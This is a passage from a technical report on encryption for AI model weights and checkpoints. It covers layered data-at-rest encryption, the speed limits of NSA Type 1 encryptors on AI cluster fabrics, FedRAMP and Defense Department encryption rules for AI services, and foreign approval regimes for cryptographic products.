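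- **Keys stored in the array, automatic restart:** This is the easiest to run, but the thief gets the keys with the drives. Anyone who can start the array and get past its login can read the data.
- **Keys stored in the array, passphrase at start-up:** ONTAP has an option, named after the Common Criteria, that makes an administrator enter a passphrase after each reboot. The stolen array stays locked, but so does the lab's own array after a power cut at night until somebody responds.
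- **Keys on a separate server:** The array restarts by itself as long as it can reach the server. A thief who takes only the array can't unlock it.

A separate key server is usually the best choice for a checkpoint store, provided it is in a different room and the array cannot reach it from outside the site. The key server must also be able to start before the array. If it kept its files on the encrypted array, neither could start after a power cut. The lab needs backups of the keys, because losing every copy would make the checkpoint unreadable.

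The package is best suited to drive failures. Suppose the lab keeps 100 checkpoints, totaling 1.4 PB, on 7.68 TB drives. It would need 183 drives before adding any for redundancy, and if 1% failed each year, staff would remove about two a year. If an array spread one checkpoint evenly over 20 drives, each drive would hold 700 GB of it, enough for the training state of 50 billion parameters.

If the lab has kept a drive's locking feature on, the drive locks when it is removed and loses power. Anyone who then wanted to read the data would have to break both the drive's encryption and the volume encryption. Staff often cannot erase a failed drive, but the lab could return this one to the manufacturer with much less risk than an unencrypted one. A drive that has been outside the lab's control should not go back into the array, however, because the two layers do not show whether anyone has altered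 its firmware.

To dispose of a working drive, staff can command it to destroy its data key. They can also delete the volume key, but they must also find every backup of the key manager. Deleting one checkpoint from a volume that holds others does not destroy a key, so a lab that wants to erase each training run separately should give each run its own volume. Erasing keys is not enough for classified solid-state drives, because the NSA's separate sanitisation policy requires grinding them into particles of about 2 mm.

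### Which thefts do the two layers stop?

| What the thief does | Do the layers protect the checkpoint? |
|---|---|
| Takes a failed drive from a waste bin or repair shipment | Yes, both do |
| Pulls a drive from a running array | Yes, both do, because the drive locks when it loses power |
| Takes the whole array, with its keys on a separate server | Yes, both do |
| Takes the whole array, with its keys inside and automatic restart | Little or not at all |
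| Gains an administrator's control of the running array | No |
| Steals the password of an employee who may read the checkpoint | No |
| Taps the network between the array and the accelerators | No, because the array decrypts the data before sending it |
| Copies the checkpoint from a server's local cache | No, unless that server has its own two layers |

The layers therefore protect well against theft of hardware but poorly against theft over the network, which is probably the greater danger for a lab. A hardware thief has to enter a guarded building and carry away enough of the drives, while an intruder with an employee's password can copy the 2 TB of weights through the storage system's normal interface. The array would decrypt both layers for the intruder just as it does for the training run.

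A lab can reduce this exposure by locking checkpoints it isn't using. A training run normally needs only its most recent checkpoints in case it has to restart. Suppose the lab keeps 97 of the 100 on drives that are switched off or locked, with the keys on a server that the training cluster cannot reach. An intruder in the cluster could then read only three, and the other 97 would be in the state the package was designed to protect. Locking old checkpoints helps less if the newest one is the most valuable, but it limits how much of the lab's earlier work a single break-in can expose.

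### Parallel file systems and object stores

Large training clusters often use a parallel file system, such as Lustre or IBM Storage Scale, which divides files among many servers so that thousands of machines can read and write at once. Others use an object store, such as Ceph or Amazon S3, which keeps each file as an object that programs request by name. The NSA's list includes none of these products and has no category for either type of storage.

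A lab could still run a parallel file system on top of listed products, which in the Linux design would be CACI's LUKS and Cigent's drives. The file system would do no encryption of its own, so it would probably not need to be listed, though the NSA would have to agree when the customer registered the solution. A lab using a cloud object store doesn't choose the drives or control the servers, so it could not build the two layers itself.

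Encrypting the checkpoint before it leaves the training servers would address the threat better. The storage system would then hold only ciphertext, and an intruder who controlled it or tapped the network leading to it would get nothing useful without the key. Using AES in GCM mode would also reveal tampering, which XTS does not. If the servers divided the work equally, they would encrypt about 854 MB for each of the 16,384 accelerators, which would take about a fifth of a second at 4 GB/s.

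Encrypting each checkpoint in software would amount to file encryption, which the NSA's data-at-rest package allows as one of the two layers. But Samsung Knox is the only listed file encryption product, so a government customer would need a deviation to use file encryption on a server. A private lab needs no such permission, so it could encrypt each checkpoint with a FIPS-validated software library, store it on self-encrypting drives, and release the key only to jobs that need to load that checkpoint. An intruder on a training server running one of those jobs could still read the weights in memory.

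## Can government high-assurance encryptors keep up with an AI fabric?

Type 1 encryptors, which the NSA certifies to protect classified data with a single layer of encryption, are fast enough for a link between buildings but not for the fabric of a large AI cluster. The fastest one with a publicly announced certification carries 100 Gb/s in each direction, a quarter of the capacity of one port in the reference cluster. General Dynamics has been developing a 400 Gb/s model since 2022, but as of spring 2026 there was no public sign that the NSA had certified it.

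### What the encryptor does to each packet or frame

An inline encryptor has one port on a plaintext network and another on a ciphertext network, and all traffic between the two networks goes through it. The government has its own specifications for these devices so that an encryptor from one manufacturer can decrypt traffic from another's.

The specification for IP traffic is HAIPE (High Assurance Internet Protocol Encryptor). Much like the inner IPsec gateway in a CSfC solution, a HAIPE device encrypts the whole of each outgoing packet and adds a new header addressed to the remote encryptor, so ordinary routers can forward the result over long and complicated routes. It drops any packet that its rules do not allow. HAIPE differs from commercial IPsec mainly in its algorithms and keys. Viasat's *KG-250X Product Family MSRP Price List* (2026), for example, lists a HAIPE device with "Suite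 A/B or Suite B Only". Suite A is a set of secret NSA algorithms, and Suite B is an older set of public ones that includes AES.

The Ethernet specification, EDE-CIS, is much closer to commercial practice. According to Viasat's *KG-142 Product Family MSRP Price List*, the company's 100 Gb/s encryptor uses MACsec with AES-256 in GCM mode, the same cipher and frame format that a commercial switch can use.

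The KG-142 also supports traffic flow security, which hides the pattern of the traffic. An encryptor can do this by padding frames to the same length and filling idle periods with dummy frames. Without this protection, someone watching an encrypted link could see when a lab moves a checkpoint and estimate its size. The dummy traffic uses capacity that the real traffic may need.

Ethernet encryption adds fewer bytes than IP encryption, but this matters little for AI traffic. Shephard Media's *KG-350 encryptor Type-1 certified* reports a throughput gain of up to 45% for a Raytheon Ethernet device built to an earlier NSA specification. A gain that large probably requires very small packets. The gain on a 1,500-byte packet is under 2% with the overheads given earlier for commercial equipment (56 bytes for IPsec and 32 for MACsec).

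### How fast are current devices?

The manufacturers' own pages are almost the only public source of speeds, and manufacturers count speed in different ways. Viasat describes a device that carries 100 Gb/s each way as "200 Gbps full duplex", while General Dynamics would call the same device "100 Gb/s full-duplex". In the trade press, Defense Advancement's *KG-255X Inline Network Encryptor* gives the KG-255X a throughput of 2 Gb/s and an aggregate of 1 Gb/s, which must be the wrong way round.

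The table separates the two ways of counting. Most of the figures for the TACLANE range come from General Dynamics Mission Systems' *TACLANE E-Series High Speed Encryption Solutions (100Gb-1.6Tb)*. The last row covers a German device outside the Type 1 system, with figures from Rohde & Schwarz's *R&S®SITLine ETH-XL*. None of the figures are independent measurements.

| Device | Traffic | One direction | Both directions | Maker's latency figure | Public evidence of Type 1 certification |
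|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACLANE-ASP with two ES400 modules | Ethernet | 800 Gb/s | 1,600 Gb/s | None | None found |
| TACLANE-ASP with two ES100 modules | Ethernet | 200 Gb/s | 400 Gb/s | "Near zero" | None found |
| KG-142 | Ethernet | 100 Gb/s | 200 Gb/s | "Near-zero" | March 2017 |
| TACLANE-ES10 | Ethernet | 10 Gb/s | 20 Gb/s | None found | October 2023 |
| TACLANE-10G | IP | 10 Gb/s, judging by its name | Not stated | None found | April 2015 |
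| KG-255X | IP or Ethernet | 1 Gb/s | 2 Gb/s | None found | Yes, undated |
| SITLine ETH-XL | Ethernet | 200 Gb/s over two lines | 400 Gb/s | Under 3 µs | Not applicable |

The German figure is more helpful than "near zero", which is too vague to use as a specification. Thales' *Securing US Govt Data in Motion* (2020) gives a similar figure for commercial encryptors, under 4 µs at 10 Gb/s. A Type 1 device's latency may be higher or lower than either figure.

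General Dynamics advertises its 800 Gb/s box as eight times faster than any other Ethernet encryptor. That figure comes from comparing two ES400 modules with a single KG-142. One module is four times as fast as a KG-142. Because no single module can encrypt an 800 Gb/s port, the traffic would have to be split between two 400 Gb/s connections.

It is unclear whether the newer ES100 and ES400 modules are certified or in use. When the NSA certified the ES10, General Dynamics Mission Systems' *TACLANE ES-10 High Speed Ethernet Encryptor KG185A* (2023) said that the ES100 and ES400 would "soon follow". The company's *TACLANE E-Series High Speed Encryption Solutions* (2026) offers operator training for the ES10 and ES100, so the ES100 may already be close to use, but the page does not claim that the NSA has certified it. In mid-2026, Viasat's *KG-142 Ethernet Data Encryptor (EDE-CIS)* still described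 the KG-142 as the "first and only fielded" device of its speed, although a product page is weak evidence about a competitor's devices.

### Encrypting every accelerator's traffic

The reference cluster's 16,384 ports carry 6,553,600 Gb/s in one direction. If each device encrypts R Gb/s in one direction, covering every port once takes 6,553,600 / R devices. If a lab placed an encryptor beside each accelerator port, the switches would forward ciphertext. Placing encryptors at both ends of every link would double the number of devices, and the switches would handle plaintext, as they do with MACsec.

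| Device | Beside each accelerator port | At both ends of each link |
|---|---|---|
| TACLANE-ASP with two ES400 modules | 8,192 | 16,384 |
| TACLANE-ASP with two ES100 modules | 32,768 | 65,536 |
| KG-142 | 65,536 | 131,072 |
| TACLANE-ES10 | 655,360 | 1,310,720 |

These totals leave out the links between switches. If the accelerators had 800 Gb/s ports, every total would double again.

The smaller arrangement probably wouldn't work. Switches in a large fabric usually choose a path using the IP header, which the encryptor hides. Each encryptor also needs a separate association for every partner it connects to directly. General Dynamics Mission Systems states a limit of 32 associations for an ES100 module but doesn't state one for the ES400. An accelerator in a large training run may exchange data with far more than 32 others.

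Putting encryptors at both ends of each link avoids these problems but needs 16,384 of the fastest boxes. At one rack unit each, they would fill about 390 racks of 42 units. A box with two ES100 modules uses 200 W. General Dynamics gives no power figure for the ES400, but at the same 200 W per box, the total would be 3.3 MW. The company claims an average of more than 250,000 hours between failures for one box, or about 28 years. With 16,384 boxes, one would fail roughly every 15 hours, and each failure could interrupt the training run.

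The KG-142 is the only one of the three fastest options with a known certification, but its cost would be prohibitive. Viasat's undated list price is $155,000, so 131,072 units would cost about $20 billion before any discount. The quantity is just as unrealistic, because one AI cluster would need more KG-142s than the number of TACLANE-Micro encryptors US forces had in the field. Janes (2020) quotes a General Dynamics executive who put that number at 125,000 and said the TACLANE-Micro was probably the country's most widely used network encryptor.

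Latency would matter less for large transfers than for small messages. A message crossing one switch would pass through four encryptors, which would add up to 12 µs at the German device's latency. Sending 1 GB through a 400 Gb/s port takes 20,000 µs, so the added delay would be negligible. But a short message normally crosses a fabric in a few microseconds, and accelerators that wait for many such messages would lose time on each one.

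### Links between buildings and sites

A Type 1 encryptor suits a link between sites much better, because a lab needs only one device at each end and the traffic can be far lighter. The table shows how long each device would take to move the model at full speed, excluding overhead.

| Speed in one direction | Example | 2 TB of weights | 14 TB checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gb/s | KG-255X | 4.4 hours | 31 hours |
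| 10 Gb/s | TACLANE-ES10 | 27 minutes | 3.1 hours |
| 100 Gb/s | KG-142 | 2.7 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 400 Gb/s | One ES400 module | 40 seconds | 4.7 minutes |
| 800 Gb/s | Two ES400 modules | 20 seconds | 2.3 minutes |

For an occasional backup or a new model release, 19 minutes is fast enough. Two KG-142s cost $310,000 at list price, which is small next to the cost of training a frontier model. Going faster would also require faster storage, since a 400 Gb/s transfer has to read 50 GB every second at one end and write it at the other.

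Latency hardly matters here. Light takes about 5 µs to travel a kilometre of fibre, so two encryptors that each add 3 µs add as much delay as 1.2 km of extra fibre.

Suppose instead that a lab trains one model across two sites, and each site must send the other 2 TB of gradients, the corrections that accelerators calculate at each training step. A pair of KG-142s would take 160 seconds to exchange them, and the accelerators could be idle most of the time. To finish in one second, the lab would need 160 KG-142s or 20 fully equipped TACLANE-ASPs at each site. The KG-142s would have a total list price of about $50 million. Training methods that exchange data less often would need fewer encryptors.

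### How do evaluated commercial routers compare?

Commercial MACsec equipment reaches much higher speeds. The Cisco ASR 9000 line card on the NSA's components list, certified in January 2025, appears from its model number to have ten 400 Gb/s ports. Together they would carry 4,000 Gb/s in one direction, as much as 40 KG-142s or five TACLANE-ASPs with two ES400 modules each.

This comparison assumes the card can run MACsec on all ten ports at full speed, which its listing does not show. A buyer would have to find the encrypted rate in Cisco's specifications, then test it with realistic packet sizes.

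The commercial design also needs its second layer, which could come from the Juniper or Nokia routers on the same list. Each link would then need four devices instead of two, and the slower layer would limit the link's speed. This is still the more practical choice for a lab that wants 400 Gb/s between sites and holds no classified data, because the lab can buy the equipment and create its own keys.

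### What keeps Type 1 encryptors slow?

The cipher itself is fast enough. GCM mode can encrypt many blocks at once, because each block's part of the key stream depends only on the key, the initialisation vector and the block's position. A 400 Gb/s stream contains about 3.1 billion 16-byte blocks a second. A circuit that completes one block per cycle at 1 GHz handles 128 Gb/s, so four of them are enough. NVIDIA already builds 400 Gb/s encryption into a network card.

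Besides encrypting, a high-assurance device must keep plaintext and ciphertext apart even when a component fails, and it must respond to tampering. The KG-142, for example, has an ignition key that unlocks it and a separate key for recovering it after a tamper alarm. These features take up space and design time, but they don't have to process every bit of traffic, so they don't explain a fourfold gap in speed.

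Development and certification explain part of the delay. General Dynamics' *GD Mission Systems Receives NSA Contract for High Assurance Ethernet Encryptor* (2022) announced a contract for a "certifiable" 400 Gb/s device in May 2022. In January 2024, General Dynamics Mission Systems' *High Assurance Encryptor Manufacturer Announces Unique KMI-Enabled Product Offering* (2024) still described the 100 Gb/s module as "in development", so the company was not just waiting for NSA approval at that point. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the time since then has gone to development and how much to certification.

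The small market is probably a larger cause. The NSA had to pay for the 400 Gb/s design, which suggests that manufacturers did not expect enough sales to develop it themselves. The government helped with the previous generation too. NRO's *Government Furnished Items and Equipment Requirements* (2019), a released document from the agency that runs US spy satellites, lists items to be supplied to a contractor, including a government-built prototype of a 100 Gb/s Ethernet encryptor, its core design and test data. Manufacturers outside the Type 1 system seem to face the same limit, since Rohde & Schwarz's *R&S®SITLine* range still stops at two 100 Gb/s lines, so NSA certification can't be the whole explanation.

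Viasat's prices fit this account. A KG-142 limited to 10 Gb/s costs $69,000, and the software licence that raises it to 100 Gb/s costs another $94,600. More than half of the total is for permission to use hardware the customer already has. A company that sells few units has to recover its development costs from those sales, so a much larger order might lower the price considerably.

Even fast, cheap encryptors would be subject to the rules on keys and custody. Most Type 1 encryptors are controlled cryptographic items, which an organisation must track and store under government rules. Their keys normally come from the government's Key Management Infrastructure. General Dynamics registers each new TACLANE E-Series device with this system before shipping it, so the device can receive keys over the network. The device can also use keys that staff load in advance, but a private lab would still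 need government approval to own it. When the NSA certified the TACLANE-10G, General Dynamics (2015) announced only that US government organisations could order it. Shephard Media mentions "commercial customers" for Raytheon's device, but these are probably contractors that do classified work.

The government has approved some encryptors with lighter handling rules, but they are much slower. Viasat's *IPS-250X Product Family MSRP Price List* advertises a device for data up to Secret that "ships without COMSEC handling or logistics" (COMSEC handling refers to the special custody procedures for government encryption equipment). It carries 100 Mb/s in each direction, as does the similar TACLANE-C175N in General Dynamics Mission Systems' *TACLANE Network Encryption*. Moving the 14 TB checkpoint through either device would take about 13 days.

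## What encryption must AI services sold to the US government use?

At FedRAMP's highest level, an AI company must protect federal data with FIPS-validated cryptographic modules or updated versions of them. At the next level down, which covers OpenAI's own government service, FedRAMP only recommends them. The NSA's rules apply to classified data instead. All of these requirements are for the government's data, so they cover a model's weights only when the weights are also government data.

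### FedRAMP classes and Defense Department Impact Levels

FedRAMP assesses a cloud service once so that many agencies can use the result. It used to rate services Low, Moderate or High according to the harm a breach would do. High was for data such as police or health records, where a breach could be catastrophic.

In June 2026 FedRAMP replaced these levels with classes. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), Low became Class B, Moderate became Class C and High became Class D. Class A is a new starting point for companies that plan to move to a higher class. FedRAMP also now "certifies" a service instead of "authorising" it, because each agency must still decide whether to use the service.

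A higher FedRAMP class means that the provider has supplied more evidence, not that its system is more secure. Schellman, an assessment firm, reports that FedRAMP has said a Class B system can be more secure than a Class D one.

The Defense Department has its own Impact Levels, which build on FedRAMP's assessment and add military requirements.

| Impact Level | Data | Where the service runs | Encryption rules |
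|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, such as export-controlled designs | A cloud that meets the department's added requirements | FIPS 140 |
| 5 | More sensitive unclassified information, and unclassified national security systems | Infrastructure separated from non-government customers | FIPS 140, plus the NSA's rules for national security systems |
| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | Separate infrastructure with cleared staff | The NSA's rules |

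The NSA's rules, including CNSA 2.0 for most new purchases from 2027, can therefore apply at Level 5, before any classified data is involved.

### The three encryption controls

FedRAMP currently has two routes to certification. The older one, Rev5, uses controls from the fifth revision of NIST's security catalogue. Three of them govern encryption:

- SC-8 protects information in transit, and its enhancement SC-8(1) calls for cryptography to do so.
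- SC-13 makes the provider decide where it needs cryptography and which types to use.
- SC-28 protects information at rest, and SC-28(1) again calls for cryptography.

FedRAMP (2026) includes all of these in both Class C and Class D. The two classes differ more in the controls around the encryption. Class D adds measures to prevent exfiltration, inspect encrypted communications and resist tampering in the supply chain, all of which would also help against model theft.

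Many controls contain blanks for details such as how often to do something or which information to protect. FedRAMP used to fill in most of them, but providers now choose and document most values themselves. FedRAMP explains in *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026) that its minimum values had become maximums in practice, since almost no provider tried to exceed them.

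This freedom matters for weights because one of the blanks in SC-28 specifies which information needs protection. A provider could write "federal customer data" and leave out the weights. FedRAMP and agency customers can review that choice, but they have little reason to object if the agencies' own data is safe. FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance* refers providers to the separate module rules for SC-13 and adds nothing for SC-8 or SC-28.

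### When does FedRAMP tolerate an unvalidated module?

A module can lose its certificate when it is patched. In its policy of 16 January 2025, FedRAMP generally prefers a patched module without a certificate to a certified one with a known flaw (FedRAMP, 2025).

| Module | What the 2025 policy requires |
|---|---|
| Validated, with no known flaw | Document its name, version and use |
| Newer version of a validated module | Install it promptly if it fixes a flaw; submit major versions to the CMVP within six months of release |
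| Any module with a flaw the provider cannot yet patch | Give agencies a plan for fixing the flaw or limiting the risk |
| Unvalidated, and not an update of a validated module | Give agencies a plan for replacing it, report progress, and have an independent assessor examine it fully |

The six-month limit could be hard to meet. NVIDIA's H100 spent at least 19 months in the laboratory before the CMVP received the test report. Updating a software library should take much less work than testing a new processor, but a provider depends on its supplier and the laboratory to finish in time.

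One validated layer can also be enough. If a service encrypts prompts with a validated TLS library, the network cards underneath can add MACsec with an unvalidated engine. This standard is much weaker than CSfC, which requires two evaluated layers.

The rules changed again in June 2026. FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) makes validated modules or their update streams optional in Classes A and B, recommended in Class C and mandatory in Class D. Providers in Classes B to D must still document every module that protects federal data. The new rule omits the six-month deadline. The rule has applied to new applicants on the 20x route since 4 July 2026. It will apply to existing services and all Rev5 applicants from 1 January 2027, with a grace period for services already certified.

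An agency's own legal position is less clear, because FIPS 140 binds it by law, yet it can buy a Class C service whose provider has documented a reason for using an unvalidated cryptographic module. NIST and the Office of Management and Budget are unlikely to object, because FedRAMP consulted both on the 2025 policy. A cautious agency can still require validated modules in its contract.

### How FedRAMP 20x treats encryption

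FedRAMP 20x, the newer route, will replace Rev5. Under it, providers show that they meet "key security indicators", largely through automated checks, instead of describing how they implement each control.

FedRAMP's wording on encryption has become looser. An early indicator required providers to encrypt all federal and sensitive information at rest. FedRAMP changed this for the Moderate pilot to encrypting information at rest "by default". *Service Configuration* (2026) now allows information to be "encrypted or otherwise secured". A provider could therefore argue that a locked room and a separate network protect some traffic well enough.

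The evidence requirements are stricter:

| Class | Validated modules or their updates | Automated checks for each indicator | History of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Optional | At least 1, recommended | Recommended |
| C | Recommended | At least 2 | 6 months |
| D | Required | At least 4 | 18 months |

This may be a good trade for a cloud service. Automated checks can reveal that someone turned off encryption on a storage volume yesterday, which a module certificate cannot show. But the checks would probably miss a poor random number generator, which laboratory testing is designed to catch.

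Even the Class D rule may discourage encryption in one case, because it applies only when the provider uses cryptography to protect federal data. Suppose a lab's new network cards can encrypt traffic between accelerators but have no certificate. The rule would cover the cards if the lab turned encryption on, but not if it left the traffic in plaintext and relied on physical security. A Rev5 provider would still have to address SC-8(1), but the 20x wording gives providers more freedom to make this choice. FedRAMP's 2025 policy listed avoiding this kind of incentive among its goals.

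In June 2026, Class D was not yet available through the 20x route. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) promised a pilot and set 11 June 2027 as the last day for new Rev5 applications. A lab that wants Class D for its own service may therefore have to find an agency sponsor for Rev5 by then or wait for 20x to offer it.

### What changes at Impact Level 6

At Level 6, the whole service is a national security system. The provider must use the NSA's algorithms and products from NIAP's list, and any link that leaves the protected site must be encrypted with a Type 1 encryptor or a CSfC solution. FedRAMP's preference for patched but unvalidated modules does not override these rules.

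Inside a site approved for Secret data, the accelerators can exchange plaintext, as on the red side of a CSfC network. A Level 6 service may therefore encrypt less of the traffic between its accelerators than a commercial service does, and rely more on guards, clearances and isolation.

The lab or its cloud partner has to copy the weights into this environment. The site's protection covers that copy but not the original on the lab's own systems. If the agency fine-tuned its copy on classified documents, the new weights would have to be handled as classified too.

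### Which models are available at which level?

OpenAI has the best-documented recent authorisation for its own service. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that ChatGPT Enterprise and its API had reached FedRAMP 20x Moderate, now called Class C. In August, OpenAI's *Product compliance status* listed its two government products under FedRAMP Low, FedRAMP Moderate and a Texas state programme, but not FedRAMP High or any Impact Level.

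Agencies get most other frontier models through a cloud company. The remaining rows of the table rely on 2025 announcements by Microsoft, Amazon and the Defense Department. These announcements are weaker evidence of what an agency can use now.

| Models | Served through | Level announced | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT and API | OpenAI's government service | FedRAMP 20x Moderate | 27 April 2026 | OpenAI |
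| OpenAI's models | Microsoft's government cloud | Impact Level 6 | 2025 | Microsoft |
| Anthropic's Claude | Amazon Bedrock in AWS GovCloud | FedRAMP High; Impact Levels 4 and 5 | 2025 | Amazon |
| Meta's Llama | Amazon Bedrock in AWS GovCloud | FedRAMP High; Impact Levels 4 and 5 | 2025 | Amazon |
| Google's Gemini | GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's AI platform | Impact Level 5 | December 2025 | Defense Department |
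| xAI's Grok | GenAI.mil | Impact Level 5, planned | December 2025 | Defense Department |

Amazon's approvals covered particular versions of Claude and Llama, and AI companies replace their models every few months. A department can also stop buying a model while the cloud service remains authorised. A buyer should check the exact model and region in the FedRAMP marketplace or with the Defense Department before relying on any of these rows.

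### How a model inherits a cloud's controls

A service that runs inside a certified cloud inherits the cloud's guards, hardware and drive encryption, so its provider has to prove compliance only for what it adds or configures, such as its own software, user accounts and encryption settings.

AI models are commonly supplied to the government either through the lab's own service or through a cloud provider's. OpenAI manages its own FedRAMP service, so it is responsible for the certification and can inherit controls from any certified cloud the service runs on. Amazon runs Bedrock and holds its authorisation, while Anthropic supplies the Claude model. An approval for Claude on Bedrock therefore provides evidence about Amazon's systems but almost none about Anthropic's.

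Inheritance also makes the encryption harder to trace. Providers list the module that protects each data flow in a table called Appendix Q. FedRAMP's *SSP Appendix Q Cryptographic Modules Table* (2023) tells them to write "No FIPS" where the cryptography is unvalidated. For an inherited module, under the 2025 policy they enter the cloud's FedRAMP identifier instead of a certificate number, because they may not know the number. An agency that wants to know which module encrypts a particular drive may have to ask the cloud company.

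### What lies inside OpenAI's boundary?

OpenAI's government service is separate from its commercial one. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, the government version of ChatGPT has fewer features, and agencies must reach the API through a designated government address. Requests sent to the ordinary address do not use the certified service.

Two definitions largely determine what else is inside the boundary. FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) includes everything likely to handle federal customer data or to affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. FedRAMP (2026) defines federal customer data as what an agency or its users supply to the service. The table applies these definitions to OpenAI's service. OpenAI was authorised under the pilot's version of the rules, so its actual boundary may differ.

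| Part of the system | Inside the boundary? | Does the module rule apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, uploaded files and saved conversations | Yes | Yes |
| Copy of the weights that answers agencies' prompts | Probably | No |
| Traffic between the accelerators running that copy | Yes | Probably, if the traffic is encrypted |
| Original weights and training checkpoints | Probably not | No |
| Training cluster | Probably not | No, unless it uses agency data |

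The copy of the model weights used to serve agencies is probably within the scope of the assessment, because it processes their prompts and could give them false answers if altered. But the weights are OpenAI's property, not federal customer data, so an assessor could examine the server that holds them without requiring OpenAI to encrypt them with a validated cryptographic module. In practice, the same encrypted drives may hold the agencies' files and the weights, which would protect the weights too.

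The case for protecting traffic between accelerators is stronger. A model with 2 TB of weights, like the reference model, does not fit in one accelerator's memory, so several accelerators have to share the work and exchange intermediate results calculated from the prompt. An eavesdropper might be able to reconstruct part of the prompt from these results. OpenAI should treat them as agency data, but at Class C it could secure the traffic without encryption or use an unvalidated module, provided it documents its reasons.

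The training cluster is the hardest part to classify as in or out of scope. Someone who tampered with training could make the finished model leak agencies' prompts, so the scope rule, read literally, might cover the cluster. However, FedRAMP limits the rule to effects that are "likely", and a provider can reduce this risk by checking and testing the finished weights before deployment. The more natural reading excludes the cluster, as long as OpenAI does not train on agency data. The contractor rule ordered in June 2026 could still cover the cluster if its final version applies to contractors' own systems.

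A FedRAMP certificate therefore gives little assurance that a lab can keep its weights secret. If OpenAI uses the same weights in its commercial and government services, a thief can try to steal them from the commercial servers or the training cluster instead.

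## What do governments outside the United States require?

Other governments also test encryption products before relying on them, and they often require their own approval even for products the US has approved. Canada shares the US programme for testing modules. European governments approve individual products for classified data and strongly favour European manufacturers. China and South Korea have their own algorithms. Most of these rules affect a private AI data centre only if it handles government data, although broader security laws can also apply.

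### Shared standards for testing

FIPS 140-3 takes its technical requirements from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, and its tests from a companion standard, ISO/IEC 24759. Canada helps run the CMVP and accepts the same certificates, so a vendor needs to go through validation only once for both governments.

Other countries can combine ISO/IEC 19790 with their own lists of approved algorithms. Two governments might therefore test a module's key handling in much the same way and still reject each other's certificates.

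ISO (2025) published a new edition of the module standard on 26 February 2025, with four security levels and 11 areas of requirements. INCITS (2025), an American standards body, has adopted the text unchanged, but that does not change FIPS 140-3. According to atsec's *Exciting News*, FIPS 140-3 is based on the 2012 edition, with corrections from 2015, and on the 2017 edition of the tests. NIST still listed the older text in March 2026. A vendor whose foreign customer asks for the 2025 edition may have to test the same module against both editions.

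Governments more readily accept each other's evaluations of whole products. Canada's signals intelligence agency, the Communications Security Establishment, publishes *Certified products*, a list of Common Criteria certificates that other members of the recognition arrangement also accept. A buyer's own government can still require a particular protection profile.

### Approval for classified data

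Germany's BSI approves products for government classified information. Its process resembles NSA certification more than a NIAP evaluation. The manufacturer first submits a draft security target, a description of the architecture and an outline of the cryptography. BSI then requires detailed evidence, including test results, a vulnerability analysis and the source code, which a NIAP laboratory does not get. It requires more evidence at higher classification levels.

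Normally only a federal authority that will use the product can apply, so a manufacturer needs a government customer first. BSI charges no fee, but the manufacturer must cover its own costs. BSI gives no standard duration because the work depends on the product's complexity, the classification level and the quality of the documents.

The approval expires after a set time, though BSI usually extends it at least once. It applies only to the exact version named, so a new version needs another evaluation, usually limited to the security-relevant changes. If no approved product is available, BSI can temporarily authorise an unapproved one and set conditions for its use. A Bundestag paper distinguishes products that must have approval from those that should have it, with exceptions possible for the second group.

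BSI's *Layer-2-Encryptor* (2021) requires encryptors that connect two trusted networks over Ethernet to protect the confidentiality and integrity of data and to authenticate both ends. This profile covers Germany's lowest classification, VS-NfD ("for official use only").

EU classified information needs a further check. A member state first approves the product, then a qualified agency from another member state evaluates it again. The Council of the European Union's *IA Security Policy on the Approval and Withdrawal process for Cryptographic Products* (2026) also provides for interim approvals:

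| | EU approval | Interim approval |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible products | Products that have passed both evaluations | Products without a valid EU approval, including those made outside the EU |
| Written consultations | Two weeks at each of two committees | Three weeks at one committee and two at the other |
| Duration | Until withdrawal, or an expiry date if there is one | Normally no more than 12 months |
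| Publication | Public list, except for special-purpose or classified products | None |

The consultations take at least four weeks for a full approval and five for an interim one, in addition to the time needed for evaluations. Anyone requesting interim approval must also explain why an EU-approved product is unsuitable and how they plan to replace the foreign product. British products count as foreign because the UK has left the EU.

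The Council of the European Union's *List of approved cryptographic products (LACP) for protecting EU Classified Information (EUCI)* (2026) has 59 entries, all from manufacturers in the EU. Germany's BSI carried out the first evaluation of 29 of them, the Dutch agency 13 and France's ANSSI 11. One entry is an encryptor for ISDN telephone lines that the Council first approved in 2004, so being listed doesn't show that a product is modern.

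Of the listed Ethernet encryptors with a speed in their names, Rohde & Schwarz's SITLine ETH40G is the fastest. It is approved for RESTRICTED, the lowest EU classification, and at 40 Gb/s it could move the reference model's 14 TB checkpoint in about 47 minutes. The only Ethernet encryptor approved for SECRET runs at 1 Gb/s and would take 31 hours. The list gives no speed for Rohde & Schwarz's newer SITLine ETH NG, so faster approved equipment may exist.

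NATO has its own approvals for its classified data. Rohde & Schwarz's *High security for classified information* claims that the company's BSI approvals are also valid for NATO RESTRICTED and EU RESTRICTED. The EU list supports this for several SITLine models, but a buyer should check the exact product with the relevant authority.

### National algorithms and licensing

China's Cryptography Law, in force since 2020, separates encryption for state secrets from "commercial" encryption for everything else. The state can require testing or certification of commercial products that affect national security, and licences for some imports. China's standard algorithms include the SM4 cipher and SM2, an elliptic-curve method. SM4 has only 128-bit keys and a quantum computer could break SM2, so neither satisfies CNSA 2.0.

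China is also developing its own post-quantum algorithms. *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region*, from the mobile industry's trade association, GSMA, gives a submission period from 10 October 2025 to 30 June 2026. A manufacturer that adds ML-KEM today may therefore have to add a Chinese algorithm later. GSMA lists Australia, Belgium and Canada as following NIST's choices.

South Korea validates modules for government use against requirements based on ISO/IEC 19790, but its programme has long centred on Korean ciphers such as ARIA and LEA. Four Korean post-quantum algorithms won a national competition in January 2025. A manufacturer could reuse much of its FIPS 140-3 documentation but would still need a Korean certificate.

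### Post-quantum dates

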